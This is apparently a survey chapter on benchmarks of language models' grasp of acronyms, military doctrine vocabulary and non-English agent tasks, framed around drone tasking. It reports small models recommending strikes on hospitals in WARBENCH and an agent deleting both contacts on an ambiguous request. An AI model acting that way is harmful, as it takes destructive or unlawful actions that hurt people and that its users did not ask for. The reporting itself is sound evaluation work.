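### Why 0.96 in English and 0.679 in German aren't comparable

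Most tests of how models handle abbreviations come from medicine, where hospital staff abbreviate for much the same reason soldiers do. Two early results, both from GPT-3.5, are often cited together. They are too old to indicate what models can do now, but they show how much a score depends on the test.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the meanings of abbreviations in English clinical notes. The best of seven prompting methods had an accuracy of 0.96, and the other six ranged from 0.82 to 0.90. The test covered only 11 acronyms in 55 notes, so the best method beat the next best by about three notes. Sivarajkumar and colleagues also rewrote their prompts after seeing results, which may have fitted the prompts to their sample.

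*Clinical Acronym Disambiguation via ChatGPT and BING* (Kugic, Kreuzthaler and Schulz, 2023) tested the same model, GPT-3.5, on a harder task. The model had to write the expansions itself for 100 acronyms from German discharge summaries, each shown with a 70-character window of text. The researchers had already removed numbers, symbols and common function words. A medical expert listed the acceptable answers. GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.679.

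F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the expansions a system gives that are correct. Recall is the share of all the expansions it should have found that it did find. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.740 and a recall of 0.627, which gives an F1 score of 0.679. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. Kugic and colleagues also tried extracting expansions from Bing search results. In its most cautious setting, that method reached a precision of 0.750 but a recall of only 0.101. Its F1 was 0.179, whereas a plain average of the two would be 0.43.

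F1 weights missed and wrong expansions equally, but in a tasking system wrong expansions are worse. If the system leaves an acronym unexpanded, it can ask the commander, whereas a wrong expansion goes into the task. The cautious Bing method tended to make the safer error, but a crew whose software recognised only one acronym in ten would have to answer too many questions.

Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so the closest German figure is probably the recall of 0.627, not the F1. Comparing against recall makes the gap look wider, but the tests also differ in their acronyms, the amount of context and the freedom to choose a favourable prompt. The English notes came from a published dataset, and *Clinical Insights* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2024), a review that quotes both scores, warns that models may have memorised terms from such datasets. Language probably also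 accounts for some of the gap, since a later study by Kugic's group found that GPT-4 did well on English acronyms and much worse on German and Portuguese ones.

Soldiers' orders look more like the German test. The LRB order is 33 characters long, about half as long as the window GPT-3.5 had. An order also comes with no list of candidate meanings unless someone has prepared one.

### What stronger models did on French railway acronyms

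A contest set by SNCF, the French national railway, is the best available test of larger and more recent models. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. Each item was a short passage of French technical text with one acronym and between 2 and 13 possible expansions. The contest had 492 training items and 519 test items, and 95 of the acronyms in the test set never appeared in training.

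The possible meanings offered for EP, for example, include a private siding, a public inquiry, a preliminary study and a staff career interview. In 68 of the training items (13.8%), none of the options was correct. These items are useful for judging a tasking model because a system gets credit for rejecting every plausible answer.

The winning system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave them expansions from a railway glossary and, for acronyms seen in training, up to six worked examples. Hribach and colleagues balanced those examples so that the model wouldn't simply default to the commonest meaning. For acronyms that were new and had similar-looking options, the software switched to a stricter prompt that told the model not to invent meanings. These are the final test scores:

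| Setup | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard prompt only | 0.857 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strict prompt only | 0.837 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, switching between prompts | 0.894 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, switching between prompts | 0.885 |
| Several models voting, switching between prompts | 0.907 |

With the standard prompt alone, Sonnet struggled with acronyms absent from the training set and often chose a more common meaning. Opus 4.1, the newer model, scored slightly lower than Sonnet, but the difference is too small to mean much. Voting added about one point, which fits the stable errors in Wu and Xiao's study.

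Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In one worked example from Hribach and colleagues, the passage spells out EP as *embranchement particulier* (private siding), but the key marks that option and all the others as false. If the test set contains similar mistakes, a model that expanded every acronym correctly would score below 1.

The contest used orderly written text and supplied the candidate expansions, and the best system still fell well short of perfect. A tasking model with a current glossary might do about as well on published military acronyms, but would probably do worse without one. The railway result can't be used to estimate how well a model would handle LRB, because the SNCF expansions came from documents that somebody could collect.

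Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, seem to be the newest large models with published results on an acronym test. The closest evidence for the 2026 generation is GPT-6 Astra's 12.7% error rate on Wu and Xiao's invented words.

### Small models and specialist training

Drones may have to work without a network, so results from small models matter too. Aithal and colleagues ran models of roughly 2 to 10 billion parameters on a single Apple chip. They used sentences from medical research abstracts, which are tidier than real hospital notes. In 2,026 sentences with one acronym each, Apple's own model found the acronym 98.8% of the time. Expanding it was much harder. The best general model scored 0.655 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. ROUGE-L gives partial credit, so this score doesn't mean that 65.5% of answers were right.

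Models with extra medical training reached about 0.81. That test used a different set of sentences and told each model which acronym to expand, which explains part of the improvement. But the medical models clearly beat the general ones under the same conditions.

Training a model on military manuals may not fix its vocabulary. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, published in September, Keng and Sun (2026) found no such benefit in medicine. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had trained further on medical text. In one task, the models saw a term in a patient's record and chose its definition from five options. The four wrong options were similar definitions of other terms. In the other task, the models judged whether a word was being used as jargon, which the prompt described as language a layperson probably wouldn't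 understand.

| Task | Questions | Chance | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Is this word jargon here? | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The gap on spotting jargon exceeds the margin of error, but the gap on definitions does not. Keng and Sun looked at the questions that only one of the two models got right. The general model's 197 errors were almost all missed jargon, including everyday words with a special clinical sense. The medical model's 368 errors were almost all false alarms on words such as "tablet" and "addiction". For tasking, missing jargon is worse than a false alarm, because "screen" is an everyday word with a special military sense.

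Some of the medical model's false alarms may have matched expert judgment. Experts originally marked all the terms, including "tablet" and "addiction", as hard for readers with little schooling. An automatic filter then reclassified some as ordinary words because their medical definitions resembled everyday ones.

### Where Llama keeps its knowledge of terms

Keng and Sun also looked inside the two models. A Llama model of this size has 32 layers. Each contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a block that processes each token separately. The model's preference for each answer is a sum of contributions from about a thousand of these parts:

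preference = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here c is the amount one part adds for or against an answer, and w is that part's weight, normally 1. Keng and Sun measured how often each part alone would give the right answer, then switched off the most accurate parts.

The parts that mattered most for choosing definitions were mostly in the upper half of the network, and the top four were the same in both models. Switching off the top 20 reduced both models to chance accuracy, while switching off random parts did much less damage. This suggests that a small group of parts is essential for the definition task, though some of them may only turn a choice into the letter A, B or C. Spotting jargon involved many more parts, each contributing a little.

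As far as this method can show, medical training mainly strengthened parts of the model that already favored labeling a word as jargon, and didn't move the knowledge to new places. When Keng and Sun relearned the weights, the medical model's score on that task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. The adjustment removed 270 false alarms but created 146 new misses. The method doesn't capture how one part influences later ones, and the study covers only one pair of models, so the finding may not hold for larger ones.

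Nine parts of the general model helped it recognise jargon in both medicine and materials science, but didn't stand out on ordinary yes-or-no reading questions. A model may therefore have some general ability to recognise technical words. This could help with military terms that weren't in its training data, though the model still couldn't supply the meaning of LRB.

### When the model can't find the jargon

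A natural design is to have the model list the unfamiliar terms in a military order and then look each one up. An and colleagues built their Western Digital system this way. It picks out the jargon, identifies the question's technical field, fetches definitions from a company dictionary, and adds them to the question before searching documents. On 58 quiz questions for new engineers, Llama 3 averaged 21.2 correct answers on its own, 27.0 with ordinary document search and 38.0 with the full system.

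An and colleagues also tested the listing step separately. They generated 30 random abbreviations, put between one and five into each question, and asked three models to list them. Llama 3 and Mistral's model each found every abbreviation in 70% to 100% of questions, depending on how many the question contained. Shisa, a Japanese-English model, did so in 50% to 100%. An and colleagues describe the first two models as highly accurate, but 70% is not high for a step that everything else depends on.

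Some failures would break a dictionary search. Mistral's model returned "40MP in STUP" as a single term, when the abbreviations were MP and STUP, and both it and Llama 3 returned "ES/NIRE/MUBO" as one string. Llama 3, asked only to list the abbreviations, added the stock-trading term "Good Till Cancelled" next to GTC, which was a random string in this test. Shisa likewise added "Internet Explorer" next to IE. In other failures, the list was correct but followed by extra text that simple software could remove.

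The test was small and used 2024 models, so current ones may do better. Typed orders pose the same problem, though, because people join terms with slashes and attach numbers to them. If a soldier types "LRB/CP" and the model extracts it as one term, the glossary search finds nothing, even if the unit has entered LRB. The Western Digital system then tells the user to check the spelling or have the term added, so a person can at least step in. If the model misses the term entirely, the system never searches for it and the user gets no warning.

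## How well do current models know military vocabulary?

The strongest general models know published American military language fairly well, and small models know it less well. In a 2026 multiple-choice test on US doctrine and defence news, GPT-5 answered 92% of the questions correctly. General models small enough to run on a good laptop scored between 63% and 78%. Few public tests go beyond such questions by giving a model an order and checking what it does with it.

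### Why the US Army trained its own model

In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, analysts at The Research and Analysis Center (TRAC), part of US Army Futures Command, were supporting Project Convergence, a large experiment that tests whether new technologies work together. They used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to summarise and sort documents on classified networks. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that T0 handled much of the work but had difficulty with text full of Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment.

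TRAC responded with TRACLM, a family of models fine-tuned on Army publications. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of text. Ruiz and Sell downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified documents from the Army's publishing website, about 80 million tokens in total. Training a model of this size from scratch takes trillions of tokens, so the project depended on a starting model that could already process ordinary English and lacked only the Army's version of it.

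The first TRACLM was trained in one pass over the raw documents and couldn't follow instructions reliably. The second started from a larger model and was also trained on 52,000 general questions and answers to make it behave like a chatbot. For the third, Ruiz and Sell used Mixtral, a bigger open model, to turn the Army documents into about 500,000 questions and answers. Mixtral also graded each pair and regenerated poor ones up to ten times. Ruiz and Sell then added 300,000 general pairs and trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the combined set in 26 hours.

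Some of these choices look unhelpful for vocabulary. Ruiz and Sell converted the first version's training text to lower case, and a sample from the third version's training set is in lower case too. That removes the capitals that help distinguish BINGO from bingo. They also had Mixtral write one category of questions to exercise "domain vocabulary". The example they print, about whether student officers with children can enrol in officer training, contains plenty of Army terms but isn't about what any of them means.

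### What MilBench measures

TRAC built the MilBench tests to find out whether the training worked. Four of the five Army tasks come from MilGLUE, a 2023 collection that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and an Army programme office made for an older kind of language model. In the task closest to a vocabulary test, the model picks the word missing from a sentence. In the other three, it judges whether one sentence follows another, whether a sentence paraphrases a paragraph, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The fifth task, the Combined Army Test Bank, has 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point courses and the Army's Command and General Staff College.

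MilBench takes the five tokens a model rates most likely to begin its answer, discards any that aren't valid answers, and scores the most likely one left. A model that starts with a phrase such as "The correct answer is" can therefore still get credit, but only if one of the five tokens is a valid answer. The version of Meta's Llama 3 8B without chat training scored zero or nearly zero on all four MilGLUE tasks. Even Mixtral, a trained chatbot, scored 43.8% on the paraphrase task, where random guessing would score about 50%. Low MilBench scores therefore partly reflect how a model formats its answers.

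A model may have seen some of the test bank's Staff College questions in training, because they came from online study guides containing outdated exam questions.

### Class V and retrograde

Ruiz and Sell also gave identical questions to TRACLM and Zephyr-7b-beta, a general chatbot made from the same Mistral model, and printed the answers. In one conversation, the user asked which principle of sustainment matters most for getting an armoured brigade its Class III and Class V while its units advance away from their support area. In the US Army's numbered classes of supply, Class III is fuel and Class V is ammunition. TRACLM got both right, but Zephyr explained them as "consumables" and "repair parts".

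A tasking model that made the same mistake could send spare parts to tanks that had run out of shells. Zephyr had to recall what an arbitrary number stands for, and it named another kind of supply that armies need. "Class V" has no everyday meaning that could have misled it, so the error is more like expanding LRB into "logistics release base" than misreading BINGO.

Zephyr made a different sort of error with "retrograde" because the word also has a familiar civilian meaning. In Army doctrine, a retrograde is an organised movement away from the enemy, but when the user typed "Tell me more about retrograde", Zephyr described the apparent backward motion of planets.

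That comparison is a little unfair to Zephyr. The user first asked "What are the defensive tasks?", and TRACLM's answer listed retrograde among them. Zephyr took that question to be about protecting an organisation's assets, so its conversation contained almost no sign that the next question was military. Most people outside the army would also have thought of planets. In a real order, "retrograde to Line Bravo" would give a model more context.

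These transcripts illustrate two ways of misreading a term, but they don't indicate how often current models do it. Ruiz and Sell chose them to show what TRACLM had learned, and Zephyr was released in 2023.

### A newer general model caught up

TRACLM's scores rose with each version, from 31% to 58% to 70% on the Army test bank. Ruiz and Sell also switched to a better starting model each time, so Army training can't take all the credit. These are the third version's scores beside those of four general models:

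| Model | Army test bank | Next-sentence task | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM v3 (7B, Army-trained) | 69.9% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 64.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.3% | 57.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 62.6% | 52.2% | 58.5% |

Llama 3 8B had no Army training and beat TRACLM on the test bank. The difference is about 17 questions, which could be luck. TRACLM's higher average comes largely from the next-sentence task, and an updated Mistral chatbot with no Army training did almost as well on that. (The average also includes two tests of general knowledge and truthfulness.)

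Training on Army material did help, though. Mistral's first chatbot, built from the same base model as TRACLM, scored 60.8% on the test bank, nine points below TRACLM. Within about a year, better general training produced a similar gain in a model of roughly the same size.

### SALUTE: a larger test of doctrine and news

Park, In and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *SALUTE* with more material and newer models. They work at two South Korean universities and at Hanwha Systems, a defence company that provided 96% of the funding. They collected 8,119 public documents from the US Army, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and Department of War, and about 89,000 official defence news articles.

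They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it in three stages. The first stage used the doctrine, mixed with a little ordinary web text to preserve the model's general English. The second used 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and news, along with general instructions. The third used pairs of answers, one good and one flawed, to make the model more likely to produce good answers. For the military pairs, they had another model write the flawed answers with deliberate defects, such as leaving out a condition or confusing two roles. The three stages took about three days on two or three graphics chips, not counting data preparation.

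One of the training questions is why the term "dynamic target" is incorrect. The answer is that "dynamic targeting" is a process, and in doctrine, targets are classed as scheduled, on-call, unscheduled or unanticipated. Officers presumably do write "dynamic target", since otherwise the manual would not need to correct it. A model trained on the manual should therefore recognise both the phrase and the objection to it.

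For the test, Park and colleagues held back 1,200 passages from all training. Qwen3-30B, a larger model in the same family, wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-5 then rated every question for validity and difficulty, and 973 of about 8,100 remained. The right-hand column below adjusts the scores for lucky guesses, assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. Under that assumption, the share it knows is (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

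| Model | Multiple-choice score | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 63.0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 70% |
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct | 77.8% | 70% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1% | 71% |
| Salute-LLM (8B, military training) | 86.0% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 90% |

Military training added almost nine points compared with Qwen3-8B, the ordinary chatbot made from the same base. Two years earlier, TRACLM had gained about as much over its own counterpart. But Keng and Sun found no such gain from medical training when they tested medical jargon. This may be because their questions were about the meaning of single words, while most SALUTE questions are about the content of a document.

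Modest gaps in vocabulary add up quickly in text as dense as a military order. If an order contains three published terms and a model knows each with the probability in the right-hand column, GPT-5 would know all three in about 72% of such orders, Salute-LLM in 54% and Qwen3-8B in 34%. These figures are probably too pessimistic for familiar terms, because GPT-5 removed the easier questions and a real order would mostly use common words like TF.

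### How far to trust the SALUTE scores

GPT-5's 92% is probably a little too high. GPT-5 judged which questions had a correct answer key, so questions where it disagreed with the key were less likely to stay in the test. Salute-LLM had a different advantage: it trained on questions written by the same model as the test questions, using nearly the same process but different passages. Five practitioners from a defence company audited 400 of the questions, both multiple-choice and open-ended, and accepted all of them, but a question could fail one criterion and still pass.

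A third of the multiple-choice questions are about news, and some failures on news have nothing to do with vocabulary. When given an open-ended question about remarks by Secretary Hegseth, a general model with out-of-date information answered that the defence secretary was Lloyd Austin.

The category closest to a vocabulary test covers doctrinal concepts and distinctions. Qwen3-8B scored 73.7% on it and Salute-LLM scored 86.0%. On questions about conditions, exceptions and limits, they scored 71.2% and 80.6%. Those questions matter for tasking because an order's limits determine when a machine has to stop.

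Models also wrote answers to 2,638 open-ended questions, and another model graded the answers out of 100. GPT-5 averaged 72, Salute-LLM 65 and Qwen3-8B 55. These scores rate quality and aren't percentages of correct answers. Two people with defence experience graded answers to a sample of 100 questions and also put Salute-LLM ahead of Qwen3-8B.

### A laptop model that claims to match GPT-5

The most optimistic result for small models comes from *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a company that sells such a model. The company trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. The untuned model generates about 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a high-end MacBook Pro, so it can work without a network.

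EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5 each answered four sets of questions in their own words, at three levels of reasoning effort. The questions covered infantry and other combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, and another model graded the answers. In the twelve comparisons, EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven.

A tie means the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the set has only 142 questions, so the uncertainty was larger than the difference. The cyber set is the fairest of the four because a former Army cyber expert wrote it from scratch without AI help. The other three were generated with an adapted version of the software that produced EdgeRunner's training questions, although FitzGerald and colleagues removed close matches to those and had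 Army officers check the questions. All three of EdgeRunner's wins were on these sets.

On the largest set, with 5,000 questions, EdgeRunner made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort. FitzGerald and colleagues withheld the scores, so this could mean 38 wrong answers per hundred instead of 40, or 9.5 instead of 10. An error rate near 40% would be worrying in a tasking system, and one near 10% much less so. They also keep the questions secret for national security reasons, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. TRAC keeps MilBench's questions private too, so that nobody can train on them. This secrecy makes scores more meaningful but much harder for outsiders to check.

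### What the newest models do with a planning packet

OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis, the stage of military planning in which a staff reads everything it has received and defines the problem. Each model got a packet of ten to twelve invented documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. A grading model checked the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts.

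The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. Models met 58% of the requirements whose answers appeared in a single document, but only 33% of those that called for a judgement no document contained.

This is a test of planning, but a model needs some doctrinal vocabulary to attempt it. One of the twelve steps named in the instructions covers constraints and restraints. Everyday English hardly separates the two words, but in US joint doctrine a constraint is something the command must do and a restraint is something it must not do. Models passed 72% of the requirements in that step, their best result. They did worst on the commander's critical information requirements (31%). That is also a doctrinal term, but the step involves predicting what the commander will need to decide, which is hard even for someone who knows the definition.

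When models failed a requirement, they had usually left something out. In a rough keyword count, 60% of failures were omissions, 2.5% were material filed under the wrong step, and 1.6% were wrong or unsupported statements. If the newest models often misunderstood doctrinal terms, more of their content would probably be wrong or misplaced. However, 28% of failures were unclassified, and the models were working from a long packet of staff documents, which offers far more context than a one-line order.

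### Will better models close the gap?

For published American terms, the gap has narrowed as general models have improved. Llama 3 8B matched TRACLM on the test bank, and GPT-5 beat Salute-LLM by six points without any special training that Park and colleagues could identify. If a tasking system can always reach a frontier model, ignorance of published doctrine may soon be a minor source of error.

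A drone team in the field may not have that connection and would then need a smaller model. Size alone doesn't seem to help much at this scale, since Qwen3-30B beat Qwen3-8B by less than one point on SALUTE.

The models that would fit on still smaller hardware look much weaker. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine models recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Three had only about 3 to 4 billion parameters and ran on a gaming laptop. The researchers then compressed these three by storing their parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but loses precision. They scored decision quality from 0 to 1 and measured legal compliance as the share of decisions that respected the laws of war.

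| Model | Decision quality, 16-bit | Decision quality, 4-bit | Legal compliance, 16-bit | Legal compliance, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 0.12 | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 31.0% | 7.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the large models, complied with the law in 92% of cases. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

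WARBENCH tests decisions rather than vocabulary. Li and colleagues replaced the names of countries, places and weapon systems with generic labels, which removed some of the jargon a real order would contain. A model can understand every word of a scenario and still fail it, so the scores don't measure how often a 3-billion-parameter model would misread "retrograde". They do suggest that a very small model may not make up for an unfamiliar term by reasoning about the situation.

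Compression alone may not be the problem. Much of EdgeRunner 20B is also stored in 4 bits, yet its makers report near parity with GPT-5. EdgeRunner is several times larger than the WARBENCH models and was trained on military text. OpenAI also released EdgeRunner's base model already compressed, whereas Li and colleagues compressed the WARBENCH models after release. The tests differ too much to show which of these factors matters most.

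For machines that have to work offline, the gap will probably last longer than the frontier scores suggest. Much depends on how large a model the control station can run. An 8-billion-parameter model can learn a good deal of doctrine from three days of military training, but public documents can't teach it what "the last red barn" refers to.

### Knowing the definition and following the order

Like Wu and Xiao's questions, the multiple-choice tests show the model the right answer, which an order doesn't do. Zephyr might have recognised the Army's definition of retrograde in a list of four and still have written about planets when given only the word.

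MilBench, SALUTE and EdgeRunner's question sets don't require a model to write a tool call, so a model could score 100% on all three and still put the wrong end time in the Kestrel task. None of them gives a separate score for brevity words. MA-Bench and WARBENCH test more than definitions, but the model produces a staff brief or a recommended course of action, not a command that a vehicle could execute.

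These tests also cover mainly American military language. Park and colleagues describe their material as English-language and largely US-centric, and say it covers other countries' doctrine and multilingual settings less well. All of the doctrine is American, and the only source from outside the United States is British Ministry of Defence news, about 5% of the text they collected. A model could do very well on SALUTE and still not know that an Estonian officer who types CHATTER is reporting jammed radios.

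## How much reliability is lost when an order is not in English?

Agents, which are language models that carry out jobs by calling software tools, usually fail more often when the request isn't in English. The strongest agents complete roughly 10 to 20% fewer tasks in other languages than in English. Small open models can complete at least 50% fewer in a language with little training text, such as Amharic. These figures come from office, shopping, travel and customer-service tasks, not military ones, so they measure how language affects tool use in general.

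### Why models do worse outside English

Most languages have far less text online than English, so models learn them from far fewer examples. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists the shares of several languages in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that developers often train on. English makes up 43.37% of the 2025 crawl the paper used, Spanish 4.64%, Arabic 0.66%, Hindi 0.20% and Yoruba, a West African language, 0.0009%. That is about 48,000 words of English for every word of Yoruba. Training data might include a common Yoruba word often enough for a model to learn it, but hardly any examples of somebody giving an instruction in Yoruba.

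Text in these languages also breaks into more tokens, since tokenisers split up rare strings. In *BABELARENA*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated standing instructions and tool descriptions into 22 languages. In eight lower-resource languages (Belarusian, Burmese, Eastern Panjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Telugu), the text took 1.9 to 2.5 times as many tokens as in English, depending on the model, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 times in languages such as French and Russian. Split words are probably harder to interpret, as with LRB, but token counts alone don't show how many errors this causes.

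More tokens also cost more, take longer to process and fill the context sooner. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), open models with a context of 131,000 tokens ran out of room in up to 44% of the Hindi runs, 34% of the Japanese and 20% of the Chinese, and the researchers had to rescore those runs with a longer one. An offline control station may not have enough memory for a larger context.

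The third cause is that the software's commands, field names and permitted values are usually in English. A model that receives an Estonian order has to match it to English descriptions, then choose Estonian or English for each field. Kuang and colleagues found that agents working in Tamil sometimes wrote a tool's inputs in the wrong language.

Names are a particular problem. If a Ukrainian commander types a village's name in Cyrillic, but the map software lists it in Latin letters under an older spelling based on Russian, the search may find nothing or return another village with a similar name. Caciolai and colleagues found that agents often failed to consider the different forms a name could take, which explains part of their weak results in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Japanese has plenty of text online, so a lack of training text can't fully explain these results.

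### Ten languages on a simulated phone

Caciolai and colleagues at Meta published their test in August 2026. They translated an existing English test into Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. An AI agent operates a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps, and does jobs such as emailing an updated guest list or saving all the flats that match a description. Software then compares the agent's changes with those the job required. In the table, a job counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

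| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

A commander normally gives an order once, so the success rate on a single attempt matters more. Claude Opus 4.7 could still do most of the jobs in other languages, but its single-attempt rate was 14.0 points lower than in English.

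All seven agents did worst on ambiguous or impossible requests, where the right response is often to ask the user a question. Claude's score on these fell from 71.6% to 59.7% outside English, and GPT-5.4's fell from 41.4% to 31.8%. A tasking model also needs to ask when it can't identify the Bakery, and that skill, like the others, seems to weaken outside English.

In one of these jobs, the user says "Delete my contact from the US" and the phone holds two American contacts. "My contact" is singular in English, so Claude noticed the mismatch and asked for clarification in all three attempts. Nouns in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian needn't show whether they are singular or plural. Claude failed every attempt in those languages by deleting both contacts.

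Caciolai and colleagues count this as a translation fault because the translated request had lost the clue. But an order originally written in Korean could lack the same clue, since Korean has no articles either and usually leaves plurals unmarked. In Korean, "Recall the drone from the ridge" could mean one drone or every drone there.

### More looking, less doing

Some tools only read information, while others change something. In a tasking system, a read might look up a friendly position and a change might send a drone somewhere. When Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 worked outside English, they all used a smaller share of their tool calls to make changes and did more searching and browsing instead. Claude's share of changes fell from 32.1% to 29.9%, GPT-5.4's from 30.5% to 28.1%, and Kimi's from 29.3% to 28.0%.

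Despite the extra reading, the models failed more often. Failures caused by making too many or too few changes, such as adding an unwanted step or skipping a required one, rose by 10.6 percentage points for Claude and by more than 5 for the other two. Some of these failures were harmless, such as creating a calendar event with a guest missing, then deleting it and creating it again correctly, but a drone that launches towards the wrong ridge can't undo the flight by turning round.

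Errors in quantities and categories hardly increased. That is mildly encouraging for details such as "0530", which look the same in most languages. But the researchers labelled each failed run by the first check it failed, so the count could miss a wrong number in a run that had failed an earlier check.

Caciolai and colleagues also had a model sort Claude's failures by cause. The model attributed 55% of the loss to the agent, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to mistakes in the grading. Five people reviewed 140 of these labels and agreed with 91%. By the model's estimate, Claude's own errors caused roughly 8 of the 14 points it lost on single attempts.

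### Does a bigger model close the gap?

Qwen 3.5 was the only model family that Caciolai and colleagues tested at several sizes, and the gap between English and the other languages was wider in its largest model than in its smallest. The smallest of the four models did 8.1 points better in English, and the largest did 12.7 points better. On a single attempt, the largest solved 31.6% of the jobs in English, 10.0% in Japanese and 9.2% in Hindi.

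The larger model's wider gap between English and other languages is less worrying because its English success rate was also higher. The published averages imply that the smallest model lost about 45% of its English success rate in other languages and the largest about 40%. So success rates rose with model size by a similar proportion in English and, on average, in the other languages. A buyer can't count on a larger model in the same family to work as well in Hindi as in English, but it will probably still do better in Hindi than the smaller one.

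### What happens with lower-resource languages?

The phone test left out languages with very little text. In September 2026, Kuang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, tested more of these languages, using 699 tasks in 23 languages. Agents ordered food, booked travel, planned trips and shopping, handled customer-service requests and coordinated various online services. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt.

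| Agent | 7 high-resource languages, including English | 8 medium-resource | 8 low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% |

The losses between the first and last columns range from 5.7 to 9.5 points. Some of the loss may come from translation quality, which was a little lower for the low-resource languages. A model rated those translations, while human experts rated the high-resource ones.

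The types of failure also varied by language. A model labelled 1,600 failed attempts at food, travel and similar tasks in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. A wrong final result was the most common failure in all four languages, but a larger share of failures in Thai and Tamil involved misused tools or a poor sequence of steps, especially loops in which the agent kept repeating something that wasn't working. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often an agent gets stuck. In a drone system, a loop would probably show up as a delay, which is easier to notice than a wrong task but could still matter if the order expires at 05:30.

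In shopping tasks, agents made 31% to 80% more tool calls in low-resource languages than in English, perhaps because they had to keep rewording their searches of the product catalogue. A model looking up a place name in a long list could have the same trouble.

Agents also slipped into English. Kuang and colleagues examined a sample of runs in which the agent had left the user's language and found that 91.2% of the switches were to English, often in a short remark before a tool call. A commander who doesn't read English well can't check a readback that switches into it, though the same switch seems trivial in a shopping app.

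### Small open models lose most

*LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same 450 text-based tasks in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. The tasks used six working websites, built in all five languages: a shop, a discussion forum, a used-car market, a railway booking service, a government portal and an airline. Native speakers checked the translations. This October test has the widest gap between companies' closed models and open models that anyone can download. The table shows six of the eight models tested.

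| Agent | Type | English | Hindi | Amharic | Share of English successes lost in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 86.4% | 84.9% | 79.1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 85.3% | 78.7% | 68.7% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 83.6% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 18% |
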